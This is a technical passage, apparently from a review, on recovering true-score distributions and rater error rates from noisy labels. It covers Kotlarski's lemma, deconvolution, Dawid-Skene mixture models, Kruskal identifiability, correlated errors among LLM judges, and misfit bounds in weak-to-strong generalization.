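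Suppose examiners A and B mark the same essays, giving Y₁ = Y + ε₁ and Y₂ = Y + ε₂, where Y is the true score and the errors ε₁ and ε₂ are independent of each other and of Y. Each examiner's marks have a variance of 100, and the covariance between the two sets is 36. Because the two marks share only the true score, this covariance is the variance of the true scores. The remaining 64 is the variance of each examiner's errors, which we can calculate this way without knowing it in advance.

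Kotlarski's lemma, from 1967, extends this reasoning from the variance to the whole distribution:

1. The joint characteristic function of the two marks is ψ(s, t) = E[e^(isY₁ + itY₂)]. Because of independence it splits into three factors, φ_Y(s + t) φ₁(s) φ₂(t), where φ₁ and φ₂ belong to the two errors.
2. Take the logarithm, differentiate with respect to s and set s = 0. The factor φ₂(t) does not involve s, so it drops out. What remains is the slope of log φ_Y at t, plus i E[ε₁].
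3. Assume that A's errors average zero. The second term disappears, and the slope of log φ_Y at t equals i E[Y₁ e^(itY₂)]/E[e^(itY₂)], which involves only observed marks.
4. Since φ_Y(0) = 1, adding up the slopes from 0 to t gives log φ_Y(t), and hence the distribution of the true scores.
5. Dividing each examiner's characteristic function by φ_Y gives the distribution of that examiner's errors.

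Li and Vuong brought the lemma to econometrics in 1998, according to *Inference based on Kotlarski's Identity* (2018). Economists have since used it to study auctions, where each bid reflects something about the item that is common to all bidders and something particular to that bidder.

The lemma originally required characteristic functions that never reach zero. This excludes some ordinary errors, such as ones spread evenly between −3 and +3 marks. Franguridi and Moon (2025), in *Kotlarski's lemma for dyadic models*, describe a 2012 extension by Evdokimov and White that permits isolated zeros under certain conditions. Capitao-Miniconi, Gassiat and Lehéricy (2024), in *Deconvolution of repeated measurements corrupted by unknown noise*, drop the requirement altogether. They require nothing of the noise except that the two errors are independent of each other and of the true score. However,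 the true scores must not have heavy tails, meaning that extreme values must be rare enough. Any score with a minimum and a maximum satisfies this.

*A Tail-Geometric Approach to Kotlarski's Lemma with Order Statistics* (Luo, 2026) gives a more intuitive argument. Suppose errors always lie between −3 and +3 marks, and two examiners differ by 6 on some essay. One must have erred by −3 and the other by +3, so the true score is the higher mark minus 3. Because the errors are independent of the true score, essays with this gap have the same distribution of true scores as all essays. Luo extends the argument to errors without fixed limits, as long as their tails are thinner than those of a normal distribution. Both errors can then be inferred more precisely as the gap between the marks grows. This fails with normal errors, because each error remains just as uncertain however large the gap is.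 Luo uses large gaps to prove that the distribution of true scores can be recovered, and does not propose estimating it from them alone.

Not knowing the noise distribution sometimes makes estimates only slightly worse. If the two errors have the same symmetric distribution, subtracting one mark from the other cancels the true score and leaves enough information to work out the error distribution. *On deconvolution with repeated measurements* (2008) shows that in many such problems a small number of repeats gives the same performance as knowing the noise. *Density deconvolution from repeated measurements without symmetry assumption on the errors* (2014) does not assume symmetry and still obtains an estimation error that falls as a power of n when the distributions of the true scores and the noise are both fairly rough.

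When almost nothing is known about the noise, the guarantees are much weaker. For true scores with a minimum and a maximum, Capitao-Miniconi and colleagues show that the best guaranteed error falls like (log log n/log n)^β, where β measures the smoothness of the true density. With β = 1, going from 1,000 essays to a million cuts that bound by only about a third. But in their simulations, the method worked well with just 500 pairs of readings and beat an earlier estimator in most cases. The bound has to cover every possible noise distribution, so it can greatly overstate the error for a particular one.

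Independence between the error and the true score is a strong assumption, because errors must change near the ends of a scale. For example, a teacher can't overmark an essay that is worth 100 out of 100. The assumption fails completely for yes-or-no labels, coded as 1 and 0, since the error can only be 0 or −1 when the truth is 1, and 0 or +1 when it is 0. Yes-or-no labels from several teachers need a mixture model instead.

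### Unknown noise without repeated readings

Gassiat and colleagues showed that the two readings need not measure the same thing. Suppose an examiner gives each essay one mark for argument and another for style. Good writers tend to do well on both, so the true scores are related, but the examiner's errors on the two marks are unrelated. This difference is enough to separate the distribution of true scores from the distribution of errors.

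Write Φ(s, t) for the joint characteristic function of the two true scores, and φ₁(s) and φ₂(t) for those of the errors. The marks then have the joint characteristic function ψ(s, t) = Φ(s, t) φ₁(s) φ₂(t). Dividing by the product of the separate characteristic functions of the two marks cancels the noise:

ψ(s, t)/(ψ(s, 0) ψ(0, t)) = Φ(s, t)/(Φ(s, 0) Φ(0, t)).

The left side is computed from the data, and the right side depends only on the true scores. The ratio measures how the two true scores depend on each other, and the noise cancels out of it because the errors are independent. The estimator searches for a characteristic function whose ratio matches the observed one. In practice it uses a version without division, which is unstable where a characteristic function is close to zero.

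Many distributions could share the same ratio, so the theorem needs two conditions on the true scores. They must be dependent in a particular sense, which for two yes-or-no quantities means that they are not independent. Their tails must also be lighter than those of a normal distribution. An example in which all scores and errors are normal shows why the tails matter. If true argument and style scores each have a variance of 36 and their covariance is 20, errors with a variance of 64 give each mark a variance of 100. True scores with a variance of 50 and the same covariance, plus errors with a variance of 50, give marks with the same distribution. Scores on a limited scale avoid this problem in theory, but their distribution can be very close to normal, and telling the two cases apart may then take an enormous number of essays.

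The noise can have any shape. Gassiat and colleagues obtained logarithmic rates here too, and when the true values have a minimum and a maximum, these rates match an earlier result that assumed partial knowledge of the noise. Their proof that no method can do better relies partly on a conjecture, which they support with numerical experiments. They left developing a stable and efficient algorithm to future work.

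Errors are unlikely to be independent when one examiner gives both marks. An examiner who is impressed by an argument may also raise the mark for style. The method would count that shared error as part of the true relation between argument and style.

### A distribution is not a list of answers

Even with a known noise model and unlimited data, deconvolution recovers the distribution of true answers, not the answer to each item. In the example with a true share of 50%, the teacher correctly labels 45% of all items "yes" and wrongly labels another 15% "yes". An item labelled "yes" is therefore truly "yes" with probability 75%, and an item labelled "no" is truly "yes" with probability 12.5%. Without further information about the items, the best guess for each one is the teacher's own label, which is wrong for a fifth of them.

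Suppose the true scores of a set of essays average 60 with a variance of 36, the marking errors have a variance of 64, and both follow a normal distribution. For an essay with a mark of 70, the best estimate of the true score is 60 + 0.36 × 10 = 63.6, with a standard deviation of 4.8. If a second examiner also gives it 70, the estimate rises to 65.3 and the standard deviation falls to 4.1. Collecting more essays does not reduce either standard deviation.

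The two goals can conflict. The standard deviation of the true scores is 6, but that of the best single-mark estimates is only 3.6, because each estimate moves towards the average. A school that counted the estimates below a pass mark of 50 would find far too few failing essays.

### A shift shared by every reading

Step 3 of Kotlarski's argument assumed that A's errors average zero. If they really average c, the recovered true scores are all too high by c, and nothing in the data reveals it. Suppose A's marks average 64 and B's average 61:

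| True average | A's average error | B's average error | A's average mark | B's average mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | +4 | +1 | 64 | 61 |
| 61 | +3 | 0 | 64 | 61 |
| 64 | 0 | −3 | 64 | 61 |

The marks show that A is 3 marks more generous than B, but not which is closer to the truth. If we knew that one examiner was right on average, we would also know the other's average error. Without that knowledge, adding a constant to every true score and subtracting it from every error leaves the marks unchanged. Both Gassiat and colleagues and Capitao-Miniconi and colleagues therefore prove their results only "up to translation", meaning up to such a constant.

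Luo's argument has the same limit. A maximum gap of 6 marks shows that the errors span 6 marks, but they could run from −3 to +3 or from −1 to +5. In the second case, the true score is the higher mark minus 5.

The usual solution is to assume that errors average zero. This is reasonable for a calibrated laboratory instrument, but it ignores part of the problem here, because a teacher who errs systematically may be wrong in one direction on average.

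A shared error that varies between items can also distort the result, even if it averages zero. Suppose both examiners add 5 marks to long essays and take 5 from short ones, half the essays are long, and length is unrelated to quality. Their errors average zero, but the covariance of their marks is 36 + 25 = 61, where 36 is the variance of the true scores and 25 is the variance of the length adjustment. Kotlarski's method would give 61 as the variance of the true scores, because it recovers whatever the readings share. The lemma's conditions do not hold because the examiners' errors are not independent of each other, but this may not be detectable from the marks alone.

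More elaborate models can separate some kinds of shared error. Franguridi and Moon treat each score as the sum of an item effect, a rater effect and a slip. They recover the distribution of the item effect from two raters' scores for the same essay, and that of the rater effect from one rater's scores for two essays. This can separate an individual rater's leniency from the quality of the essays. But the model assumes that all the effects average zero, so leniency common to every rater ends up in the overall average. *Identification of Multivariate Measurement Error Models* (2025) extends Kotlarski's approach to several independent hidden factors, using three sets of measurements. Such a method might separate quality from a preference for length if the two affect the scores differently enough, though someone would still have to decide which factor is quality.

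The assumption that errors are independent can fail when language models are used as judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten such judges. The ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges, and by the usual formula no number of judges with that correlation would provide more than about 4.8 independent ones would. If the two examiners' errors had the same correlation, the covariance of their marks would be 36 + 0.21 × 64, or about 49, and Kotlarski's method would overstate the variance of the true scores by more than a third.

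Researchers often pool several judges, report how much they agree, and reverse the order in which the judges see the answers. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) points out that none of these steps removes a bias the judges share.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a pattern resembling a shared shift. Language models and purpose-built decision models both tended to score work lower than human raters, and made many of the same errors. The paper suggests several causes, including overly literal reading and a tendency to avoid top marks, but its data were not enough to distinguish them. The gap also doesn't establish that the models are too harsh, since the human raters may be too generous.

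## When can error rates be identified by treating labels as a mixture?

The items a teacher labels "yes" are a mixture of true "yes" and true "no" items, and so are the items it labels "no". A mixture model treats the true label as a hidden component, and its unknowns are the share of each component and the teacher's error rates. Unlike Kotlarski's lemma, it suits yes-or-no labels. The labels alone cannot determine these unknowns, so identifying them requires other information. This can come from inputs whose true answer is certain, or nearly so, when there is one teacher, or from the independence of the teachers' errors when there are several.

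### One teacher and a straight line

Suppose a teacher's error rates depend only on the true class. It rejects a fraction m of correct answers and accepts a fraction f of incorrect ones. Let η(x) be the probability that an answer with features x is correct, and η′(x) the probability that the teacher says "yes" to it. The earlier equation for the teacher's overall "yes" rate then applies to each input:

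η′(x) = (1 − m)η(x) + f(1 − η(x)) = f + (1 − m − f)η(x).

The teacher's "yes" rate, η′(x), is therefore a linear function of the true rate. It equals f where the answer is certainly incorrect and 1 − m where it is certainly correct. Inputs of these two kinds are called anchor points. A student can estimate η′(x) by learning to predict the teacher's labels, so one anchor point of each kind is enough to identify both error rates.

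Suppose the teacher's "yes" rate ranges from 0.2 to 0.9, and both ends are anchor points. Then f = 0.2, m = 0.1, and the line is η′ = 0.2 + 0.7η. Where the teacher says "yes" with probability 0.55, the true probability is (0.55 − 0.2)/0.7 = 0.5.

A student that predicts the teacher's more common label switches from "no" to "yes" at η′ = 0.5, where the true probability is only 43%. It should switch at 0.55. The student's ranking of the inputs needs no correction, because the line slopes upwards whenever m + f is below 1. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) proves more generally that every optimal test for the true classes is also an optimal test for the noisy classes, with a different threshold.

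The calculation depends on knowing that the ends of the range are anchor points. Li, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations*, call this assumption strong and hard to check from noisy data. The same range of 0.2 to 0.9 fits other explanations:

| True probability at the two ends | f | m | True probability where the teacher's rate is 0.55 | True probability where it is 0.9 |
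|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% and 100% | 20% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| 10% and 90% | 11% | 1% | 50% | 90% |
| 20% and 90% | 0% | 0% | 55% | 90% |

In the last row, the teacher makes no errors and the questions are ambiguous. Without anchor points, the range gives only upper limits of 20% for f and 10% for m, as in the earlier comparison of two groups.

Sampling error is also a problem because the method relies on the most extreme rates. Suppose 50 groups of 100 answers are all certainly correct, and the teacher accepts 90% of such answers. The highest acceptance rate in any group will typically be about 96%, so the method would estimate m as 4% instead of 10%. Averaging over all 50 groups avoids this bias, but the researcher would have to know that all 50 were anchor points.

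### A weaker condition than certainty

Scott, Blanchard and Handy introduced mutual irreducibility, and Blanchard and colleagues develop it in the longer paper. Let P₁ be the distribution of inputs among correct answers and P₀ the distribution among incorrect ones. P₁ is irreducible with respect to P₀ if it is not a mixture that gives P₀ positive weight. Mutual irreducibility means this holds in both directions. In terms of the line, η(x) must come arbitrarily close to 0 and to 1 but need not reach either, so no input has to have a certain answer.

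Suppose a quality score has no upper or lower limit and follows a normal distribution with a mean of 60 for correct answers and 40 for incorrect ones. The standard deviation is 10 in both groups, and half of all answers are correct. No score proves that an answer is correct, but the odds that it is are about 400 to 1 at a score of 80 and 22,000 to 1 at 100. These odds grow without limit as the score rises, and the odds against correctness grow in the same way as it falls, so the condition holds.

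The method fails if the scores of correct answers have a standard deviation of 15. The wider distribution dominates at both extremes, so a very low score can indicate a correct answer. The probability of correctness is lowest at a score of 24, where it is about 12%. If the teacher accepts 20% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, its lowest "yes" rate is about 28%, and the method would report f as 28% instead of 20%. The error nearly disappears when the classes are further apart. With averages of 80 and 40, the lowest probability of correctness is about 0.1%.

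Blanchard and colleagues also require that the fraction of wrong labels among the items labelled "yes", plus the fraction among those labelled "no", be less than 1. This limit on the total noise excludes the reversed explanation, in which the teacher is usually wrong.

Suppose the inputs the teacher gives one label have a different distribution from the inputs it gives the other. Under these two conditions, exactly one explanation fits both distributions, and it is the one with the most label noise (the first row of the table). If the questions are ambiguous, the method counts some of that ambiguity as teacher error. Such an explanation always exists, so no set of labels can disprove the assumption.

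The authors argue that the mutually irreducible solution is still a natural choice. They prove that it is the only solution a noise-removal procedure can give if the procedure works on every pair of different distributions, treats the two classes alike, estimates noise levels that change smoothly with the real ones, and recovers the same classes after a small amount of mixing. This supports using the solution when nothing else is known, but a researcher who knows that some questions are ambiguous has a reason to reject it.

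The motivating problem comes from nuclear safeguards, where a detector must distinguish neutrons from gamma rays. Fission produces both, and background neutrons contaminate even a good gamma-ray source, so nobody can collect pure training samples. Around half the pulses in the fission sample may be gamma rays. This proportion is a property of the source material, so a constant contamination rate is plausible. We have much less reason to expect a human rater's error rate to be constant.

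Even when the condition holds, no estimator of the mixing proportion has a guaranteed rate of convergence for all distributions. Blanchard and colleagues obtain a guaranteed rate by assuming that each class includes some inputs, called anchor points, that the other class never produces. The estimation error then falls roughly as the square root of (log n)/n. A method that can identify error rates without anchor points may therefore still need them for a finite-sample guarantee.

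### More labels, and features as extra readings

With K labels, the teacher's label probabilities for an input are a weighted average of the rows of the transition matrix, with the true label probabilities as weights. For three labels, each input is a point inside a triangle whose corners are the three rows, and anchor points lie at the corners. Lin, Pi and colleagues show in *A Holistic View of Label Noise Transition Matrix in Deep Learning* that many estimators, including some that do not assume anchor points, can be seen as searching for the smallest such shape that encloses all the points. The smallest triangle can be the right one even without a point at any corner, for example when enough points lie along its sides. If all the points are near the middle, the smallest triangle will be too small, and the teacher will seem worse than it is.

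The inputs' features can also supply information. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, consider features that are independent of one another given the true label, so that each acts like another noisy label. They prove that, with K classes, one informative label and K informative features of this kind identify the matrix without anchor points. For a yes-or-no question, two such features and a label are enough.

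They tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, after adding class-dependent errors to the labels at a rate of 30%. With features learned from the noisy labels, the average error per matrix entry was 14.5 percentage points, out of a possible 20 for ten classes. It fell to 4.4 with features from SimCLR, which learns from the images without labels, and to 3.7 with a method designed to separate the factors in an image. These last two sets of features replaced knowledge of the noise model because they came from a source that the teacher's errors had not affected.

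### When errors depend on the input

If the error rates vary with the input, the equation becomes

η′(x) = f(x) + (1 − m(x) − f(x))η(x).

Each input now has its own line, and an anchor point gives an error rate only for itself.

The anchor-point method can then be badly wrong without any sign of trouble. The earlier rater judges short answers perfectly but approves every long one, so he mislabels a fifth of all the answers. His "yes" rates still run from 0 to 1, and a researcher who took the ends as anchor points would conclude that f and m are both zero. The short answers at the ends are indeed anchor points, but the rater's error rate on short answers does not apply to long ones.

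Methods for such teachers need assumptions about how the errors vary. *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) lists several, including a limit on the error rate and additional information about the transition matrix. Another is part-dependent noise, in which each input's matrix is a weighted combination of a few matrices, one for each type of object part.

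A simpler assumption is that items fall into groups, with one matrix per group. If the groups are known, Liu and colleagues' result applies within each group. If the groups are unknown, the number of features required rises to 2GK − 1, where G is the number of groups, so a yes-or-no question with two groups requires seven features instead of two.

Grouping answers by length would isolate the rater's bias but not correct it. He says "yes" to long answers whatever the truth, so within that group both rows of his matrix are the same and his labels carry no information. These labels fail Liu and colleagues' condition for being "informative", which is that no row of the matrix is a weighted sum of the others.

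Some methods use the labels of nearby inputs as extra labels for an item. If an item and its two nearest neighbours have the same true label and the same error rates, their three labels can be treated as three labels for one item. Liu and colleagues cite measurements in which more than 99% of items shared a true label with both neighbours when the features came from a model trained on clean labels, and around 80% when the model was trained on noisy ones. Nguyen and colleagues also generate extra labels from an item's neighbours.

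Borrowing labels in this way does not help with the rater who approves long answers, because the two nearest neighbours of a long answer are likely to be long too, so he is likely to approve all three.

### Several teachers with separate error rates

In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a model for several teachers who label the same items. Each teacher has a separate transition matrix, which depends only on the true label, and the teachers' errors are independent given that label. For teachers A, B and C, the probability that an item receives the labels a, b and c is

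P(a, b, c) = Σ p(y) T_A(y, a) T_B(y, b) T_C(y, c).

The sum is over the possible true labels y. Here p(y) is the share of items whose true label is y, and T_A(y, a) is the probability that A gives such an item the label a.

If the true labels were known, estimating the matrices would be a matter of counting. If the matrices were known, Bayes' rule would give the probability of each true label. Since neither is known, Dawid and Skene alternate between the two calculations, a procedure called expectation-maximisation:

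1. Guess each item's true label, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and count how often each teacher gives each label to items of each class.
3. Use these error rates and Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each true label for every item.
4. Return to step 2 and let each item count fractionally. An item with a 70% chance of being "yes" counts as 0.7 of a "yes" and 0.3 of a "no". Stop when the estimates settle.

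No round makes the observed labels less probable under the model. However, the procedure can settle on a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall, so researchers often try several starting points.

Suppose teachers A, B and C are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, with equal error rates on both classes, and half the items are "yes". With unlimited items, majority voting gives first estimates of 89%, 85% and 77%. It overrates B and C because each teacher is scored against a majority that includes its own vote. The next round gives 88%, 82% and 72%, and further rounds bring the estimates towards the true values.

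The model also gives a probability for each item. If A says "yes" while B and C say "no", the odds of "yes" are 9 × 1/4 × 3/7, or about 0.96 to 1. The probability of "yes" is therefore 49%, even though the vote is two to one against it. Combining all three labels optimally gives the right answer for 90.2% of items, against 90% for A alone. The main benefit is that the researcher learns which teacher is best, and which items are in doubt, without any true labels.

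*Learning from Multiple Noisy Partial Labelers* (Yu, Ding and Bach, 2022) extends this kind of model to teachers that only narrow down the answer. For example, a stripe detector can narrow an image to "tiger or zebra", and a claw detector can narrow it to "tiger or lion". Adding partial teachers raised accuracy by an average of 8.6 percentage points on three text tasks. The model estimates each teacher's accuracy without true labels, but it still assumes that the teachers' errors are independent given the true label.

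### Why three labels can suffice when two cannot

The difference is partly due to the number of equations and unknowns. Two yes-or-no teachers can produce four combinations of labels, whose frequencies give three independent equations. The five unknowns are the true share of "yes" items and two error rates for each teacher. With a third teacher, there are seven equations and seven unknowns.

Equal counts do not guarantee a unique solution. A theorem Kruskal proved in the 1970s gives a sufficient condition based on the Kruskal rank of a matrix. This is the largest number r such that every set of r rows is linearly independent, meaning that no row in the set is a weighted sum of the others. For three teachers with conditionally independent errors and K true classes, all of which occur, the error rates are identifiable if the three Kruskal ranks sum to at least 2K + 2.

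With K classes, an informative teacher's matrix has a Kruskal rank of K. Three such teachers give a total of 3K, which meets the required 2K + 2 whenever K is at least 2. If one of three yes-or-no teachers guesses at random, both rows of its matrix are equal and its rank is 1. The total is then 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, short of the 6 required, so a third teacher helps only if its labels depend on the true class.

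Failing a sufficient condition does not prove that two labels are too few. Liu (2022), in the first version of *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, proves it with a counterexample, in which two labels for an item come from the same matrix:

| | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of "yes" | 70% | 80% |
| "Yes" items labelled "no" | 20% | 24.2% |
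| "No" items labelled "yes" | 20% | 7% |
| Both labels are "yes" | 46% | 46% |
| Both labels are "no" | 22% | 22% |
| Three labels would all be "yes" | 36.1% | 34.8% |

The last row shows how a third label separates the explanations. It would take about 6,000 sets of three labels for the gap to reach two standard errors, so three labels can identify the error rates but still leave them poorly estimated.

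In Nguyen and colleagues' result, the minimum number of labels per item is 2K − 1 for K classes. That is three for yes-or-no questions, 19 for ten classes, and 1,999 for WebVision, an image collection with 1,000 classes. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' minimum of three, which requires the matrix to be informative. Nguyen and colleagues' result does not require this, so it covers, for example, a teacher who labels foxes exactly like an even mixture of dogs and cats. They object that full rank is hard to relate to anything one could check about an annotator, particularly with many classes.

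Many models that are not identifiable in special cases are still identifiable for almost all values of their unknowns. This weaker property is called generic identifiability. Allman, Matias and Rhodes used Kruskal's theorem in 2009 to prove it for a wide range of models with hidden classes. Yu and colleagues prove it for their model, under mild conditions on the partial teachers.

All these results allow the swapped solution, in which "yes" and "no" change places throughout. Ruling it out requires an assumption, for example that most teachers are better than chance.

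### Three teachers by hand

If each teacher's error rate is the same on both classes, a short formula replaces expectation-maximisation. Suppose the two classes are equally common, with "yes" written as +1 and "no" as −1. If a teacher is right with probability a, the average product of its label and the true label is r = a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1. For A, B and C, r is 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4.

Nobody can observe r directly, but anyone can multiply two teachers' labels. The product is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. Because their errors are independent, its average is the product of their two values of r:

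| Pair | Share of items on which they agree | Average product |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 74% | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |
| A and C | 66% | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 |
| B and C | 62% | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 |

Multiplying the two averages that involve A and dividing by the third leaves the square of A's value:

r_A² = (0.48 × 0.32)/0.24 = 0.64.

So r_A = 0.8, and A's accuracy is (1 + 0.8)/2 = 90%. Similarly, r_B² = (0.48 × 0.24)/0.32 = 0.36 and r_C² = (0.32 × 0.24)/0.48 = 0.16, which give accuracies of 80% and 70%. The negative square roots give the swapped solution, with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30%.

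The formula also works for unbalanced classes, as long as errors are symmetric. If error rates differ between classes, the researcher has to use the frequencies of all eight label combinations, because pairwise agreement is not enough.

Without true labels, the formula estimates A's accuracy with a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points on 1,000 items. Comparing A's labels with true labels would reduce this to about 0.9 points, so the formula needs roughly seven times as many items for the same precision.

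### Teachers who make the same mistakes

Now suppose A and B are both right 80% of the time but always give the same label, while C is right 70% of the time and errs independently. A and B have an average product of 1. Each has an average product of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 with C. The formula gives

r_A² = r_B² = (1 × 0.24)/0.24 = 1 and r_C² = (0.24 × 0.24)/1 = 0.0576.

The model estimates that the twins are 100% accurate and C is 62% accurate. Because the twins never disagree with each other, it attributes no errors to them and counts every disagreement between them and C as C's error. When the twins answer "yes" and C answers "no", the model assigns "yes" a probability of 100%, although the true probability is 63%.

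The failure can't be detected from the labels. Two perfect teachers and an independent third with an accuracy of 62% would produce each combination of labels as often as it appears in the data, so the model fits the data exactly.

Weaker dependence causes a smaller bias. Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time, and the errors of every pair have a correlation of 0.21, the average Hossain and colleagues found among language models. The formula then gives each judge an accuracy of about 85%. If only two of the judges are correlated and the third is independent and right 70% of the time, the formula gives 85% for each correlated judge and 67% for the third. The dependence then also distorts the comparison between judges, making the correlated ones look better and the independent one look worse.

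Using more models from similar sources may not help. Liu and colleagues warn that as researchers add artificial labels, some will probably depend on one another because the models that produce them were trained in similar ways.

The method can fail even when teachers don't copy one another. Suppose three raters all approve of answers that are "correct or long", and each independently departs from this standard at random on 10% of items. As before, 40% of the answers are long and half of these are wrong, so the raters' standard differs from the truth on 20% of items. Each rater is right on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the answers. The average product for each pair is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so the formula estimates each rater's accuracy at 90%.

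That figure is each rater's agreement with the standard they share. The mixture model finds a hidden variable given which the raters' labels are independent, and in this example that variable is "correct or long". The variable can be identified because the raters' slips are independent, but this doesn't establish that it is the true label.

### Modelling the dependence

A fourth teacher makes some dependence visible. With four independent teachers, the average product for A and B times that for C and D must equal the same quantity for A with C and B with D, and for A with D and B with C. All three are the product of the four values of r. Suppose A and B are the twins, C is right 70% of the time and D 90%:

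| Pairing | Result |
|---|---|
| A with B, C with D | 1 × 0.32 = 0.32 |
| A with C, B with D | 0.24 × 0.48 = 0.115 |
| A with D, B with C | 0.48 × 0.24 = 0.115 |

The mismatch shows that the four teachers are not all independent. It suggests that the dependent pair is either A and B or C and D, but we can't tell which from the mismatch. The labels also fit an explanation in which A and B are always right, C is right 62% of the time, D is right 74% of the time, and C and D tend to make the same mistakes.

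If the researcher knows that A and B belong together, they can treat them as one teacher who gives a pair of labels. That teacher, C and D then provide three independent readings, and Kruskal's condition holds. With only A, B and C, merging A and B leaves two readings, which are not enough. Identification therefore depends on the number of independent groups of teachers. For language models, a researcher might group together those from the same developer or with similar training data. This grouping would rest on a judgment about the models' origins, and it would fail if models in different groups still shared errors.

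Yu and colleagues point to methods by Bach and others (2017) and Varma and others (2019) that learn particular types of dependence from unlabelled data. One way to resolve the ambiguity above is to assume that few pairs of teachers are dependent. With a fifth, independent teacher, E, the explanation that A and B are dependent requires only one dependent pair, while the explanation that they are perfect requires three (C and D, C and E, and D and E). Assuming that dependence is rare therefore favours the correct explanation. It would favour the wrong one if most of the teachers shared a bias, because the few independent teachers would look like the exceptions.

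Li and colleagues found the same obstacle for photographs that carry several labels, such as "sea", "blue" and "dolphin". To estimate the error rates for one label, say "sea", they use the other labels as extra readings. One other label is not enough. Two are enough, but only if they are independent given whether the sea is really in the picture. "Blue" and "dolphin" may meet this condition, but Li and colleagues expect that most sets of labels don't.

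Li and colleagues first estimate how often a second noisy label, such as "dolphin", appears on pictures that actually show the sea and on pictures that don't. With those frequencies known, the noisy labels "sea" and "dolphin" together identify the error rates for "sea". They estimate the frequencies from examples that a neural network learns early in training, since networks tend to fit correct labels before incorrect ones. They assume that selecting these examples does not distort how often "dolphin" appears, which they think is roughly true when the two labels depend on different features of the picture.

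That source of information is less promising when the teacher has a simple bias. A network may learn "long answers pass" as early as it learns anything about correctness, and the selected examples would then include the teacher's mistakes. A small set of trusted labels would be a safer way to obtain the same quantity, but would take an expert's time.

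## What does a student inherit when it is trained directly on the labels?

The simplest response to an unknown noise model is to ignore it and train the student directly on the teacher's labels. This can still remove some of the teacher's errors, because the student reproduces only the mistakes that its features and training allow it to learn. These limits take the place of a noise model, and they help when they keep the student from learning the teacher's mistakes but still let it learn the correct answers.

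### Errors the student can and cannot express

Suppose an examiner marks handwritten essays, and a student model learns to predict her marks from typed copies. She adds 2 marks to long essays and subtracts 2 from short ones. She also adds 1 mark for neat handwriting and subtracts 1 for untidy. Half the essays are long, half are neat, and length, neatness and quality are unrelated to one another. Her squared error averages 2² + 1² = 5.

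The student is trained on typed copies, which show an essay's length but not its handwriting. With squared loss and enough essays, it learns the average mark for each kind of typed copy, and the handwriting errors on neat and untidy essays cancel in that average. The student therefore inherits the length error, which contributes 4 to the examiner's squared error, but not the handwriting error, which contributes 1. If she gave 2 marks for handwriting and 1 for length, her squared error would still be 5, but the student's would be 1.

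Let w be the teacher's labels, h the truth and V the set of functions the student can express. Training with squared loss and unlimited data finds the function s in V closest to w, called the projection of w onto V. If V is a linear space that contains h, then s equals h plus the projection of the teacher's error, w − h. The student inherits the projected part of the error and drops the rest. The average product of these two parts is zero, so their mean squares add up to the teacher's mean squared error.

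How much of the teacher's error a student inherits depends on the data as well as on the student. The examiner gives 2 marks for handwriting and 1 for length. If neatness and length have a correlation of 0.5, her squared error rises to 7, and the student inherits 4 of that instead of 1 because it can partly predict handwriting from length.

### The gain is at least the misfit

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, extend this reasoning to any convex V, meaning a set that contains every weighted average of its members. Write d(f, g) for the average squared difference between two functions. The distance d(s, w) between the student's predictions and the teacher's labels is the misfit. If V contains the truth, then

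d(s, h) ≤ d(w, h) − d(s, w),

so the student's error is smaller than the teacher's by at least the misfit. The proof has four steps:

1. Expanding the square gives d(w, h) = d(w, s) + d(s, h) + 2E[(w − s)(s − h)].
2. Because V is convex, moving a small fraction t of the way from s towards h stays inside V. No function in V is closer to w than s is, so the move cannot bring the student closer to w. This means that t²d(s, h) − 2tE[(w − s)(h − s)] ≥ 0.
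3. Dividing by t and letting t shrink to zero gives E[(w − s)(h − s)] ≤ 0, or equivalently E[(w − s)(s − h)] ≥ 0.
4. The last term in step 1 is therefore never negative, and dropping it gives the result.

The teacher can be any function, so the theorem covers every kind of systematic error. Measuring the misfit requires no true labels. In the first essay example the misfit is 1, which equals the student's gain. But we can't tell from the misfit how much error remains. An examiner who favored neat handwriting just as much but had no length bias would produce the same misfit, and her student would have no error.

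The result depends heavily on the assumption that the student can express the truth. When Charikar and colleagues made the better model the teacher in a simulation, the misfit matched the student's loss of accuracy instead of its gain. The same happened with the original roles when pretraining data were scarce, because the larger network had learned a worse representation than the smaller one. Disagreement with the teacher therefore indicates improvement only if we already have reason to trust the student's representation.

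A second theorem covers a student that can only approximate the truth. If the student's best available function is at squared distance ε from the truth, the guarantee weakens by an amount of order √ε. Training on n labels instead of an unlimited number adds a term that falls like n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many labels. These allowances mattered in an experiment where eight small transformers each taught a larger one to predict how readily molecules dissolve in fat. The students' errors, between 1.07 and 1.24, were 0.04 to 0.17 higher than their teachers' errors minus the misfit. Choosing the teacher with the lowest error minus misfit would still have given the best student, but calculating a teacher's true error requires trusted labels.

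The theorem applies to squared loss, but classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, which penalises a model for giving the recorded label a low probability. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, prove a similar result for a family of losses that includes cross-entropy. Their main result also needs a convex set of functions. For classification without convexity, they prove a similar guarantee for weighted averages of k student models, with an extra error term that shrinks to zero as k grows.

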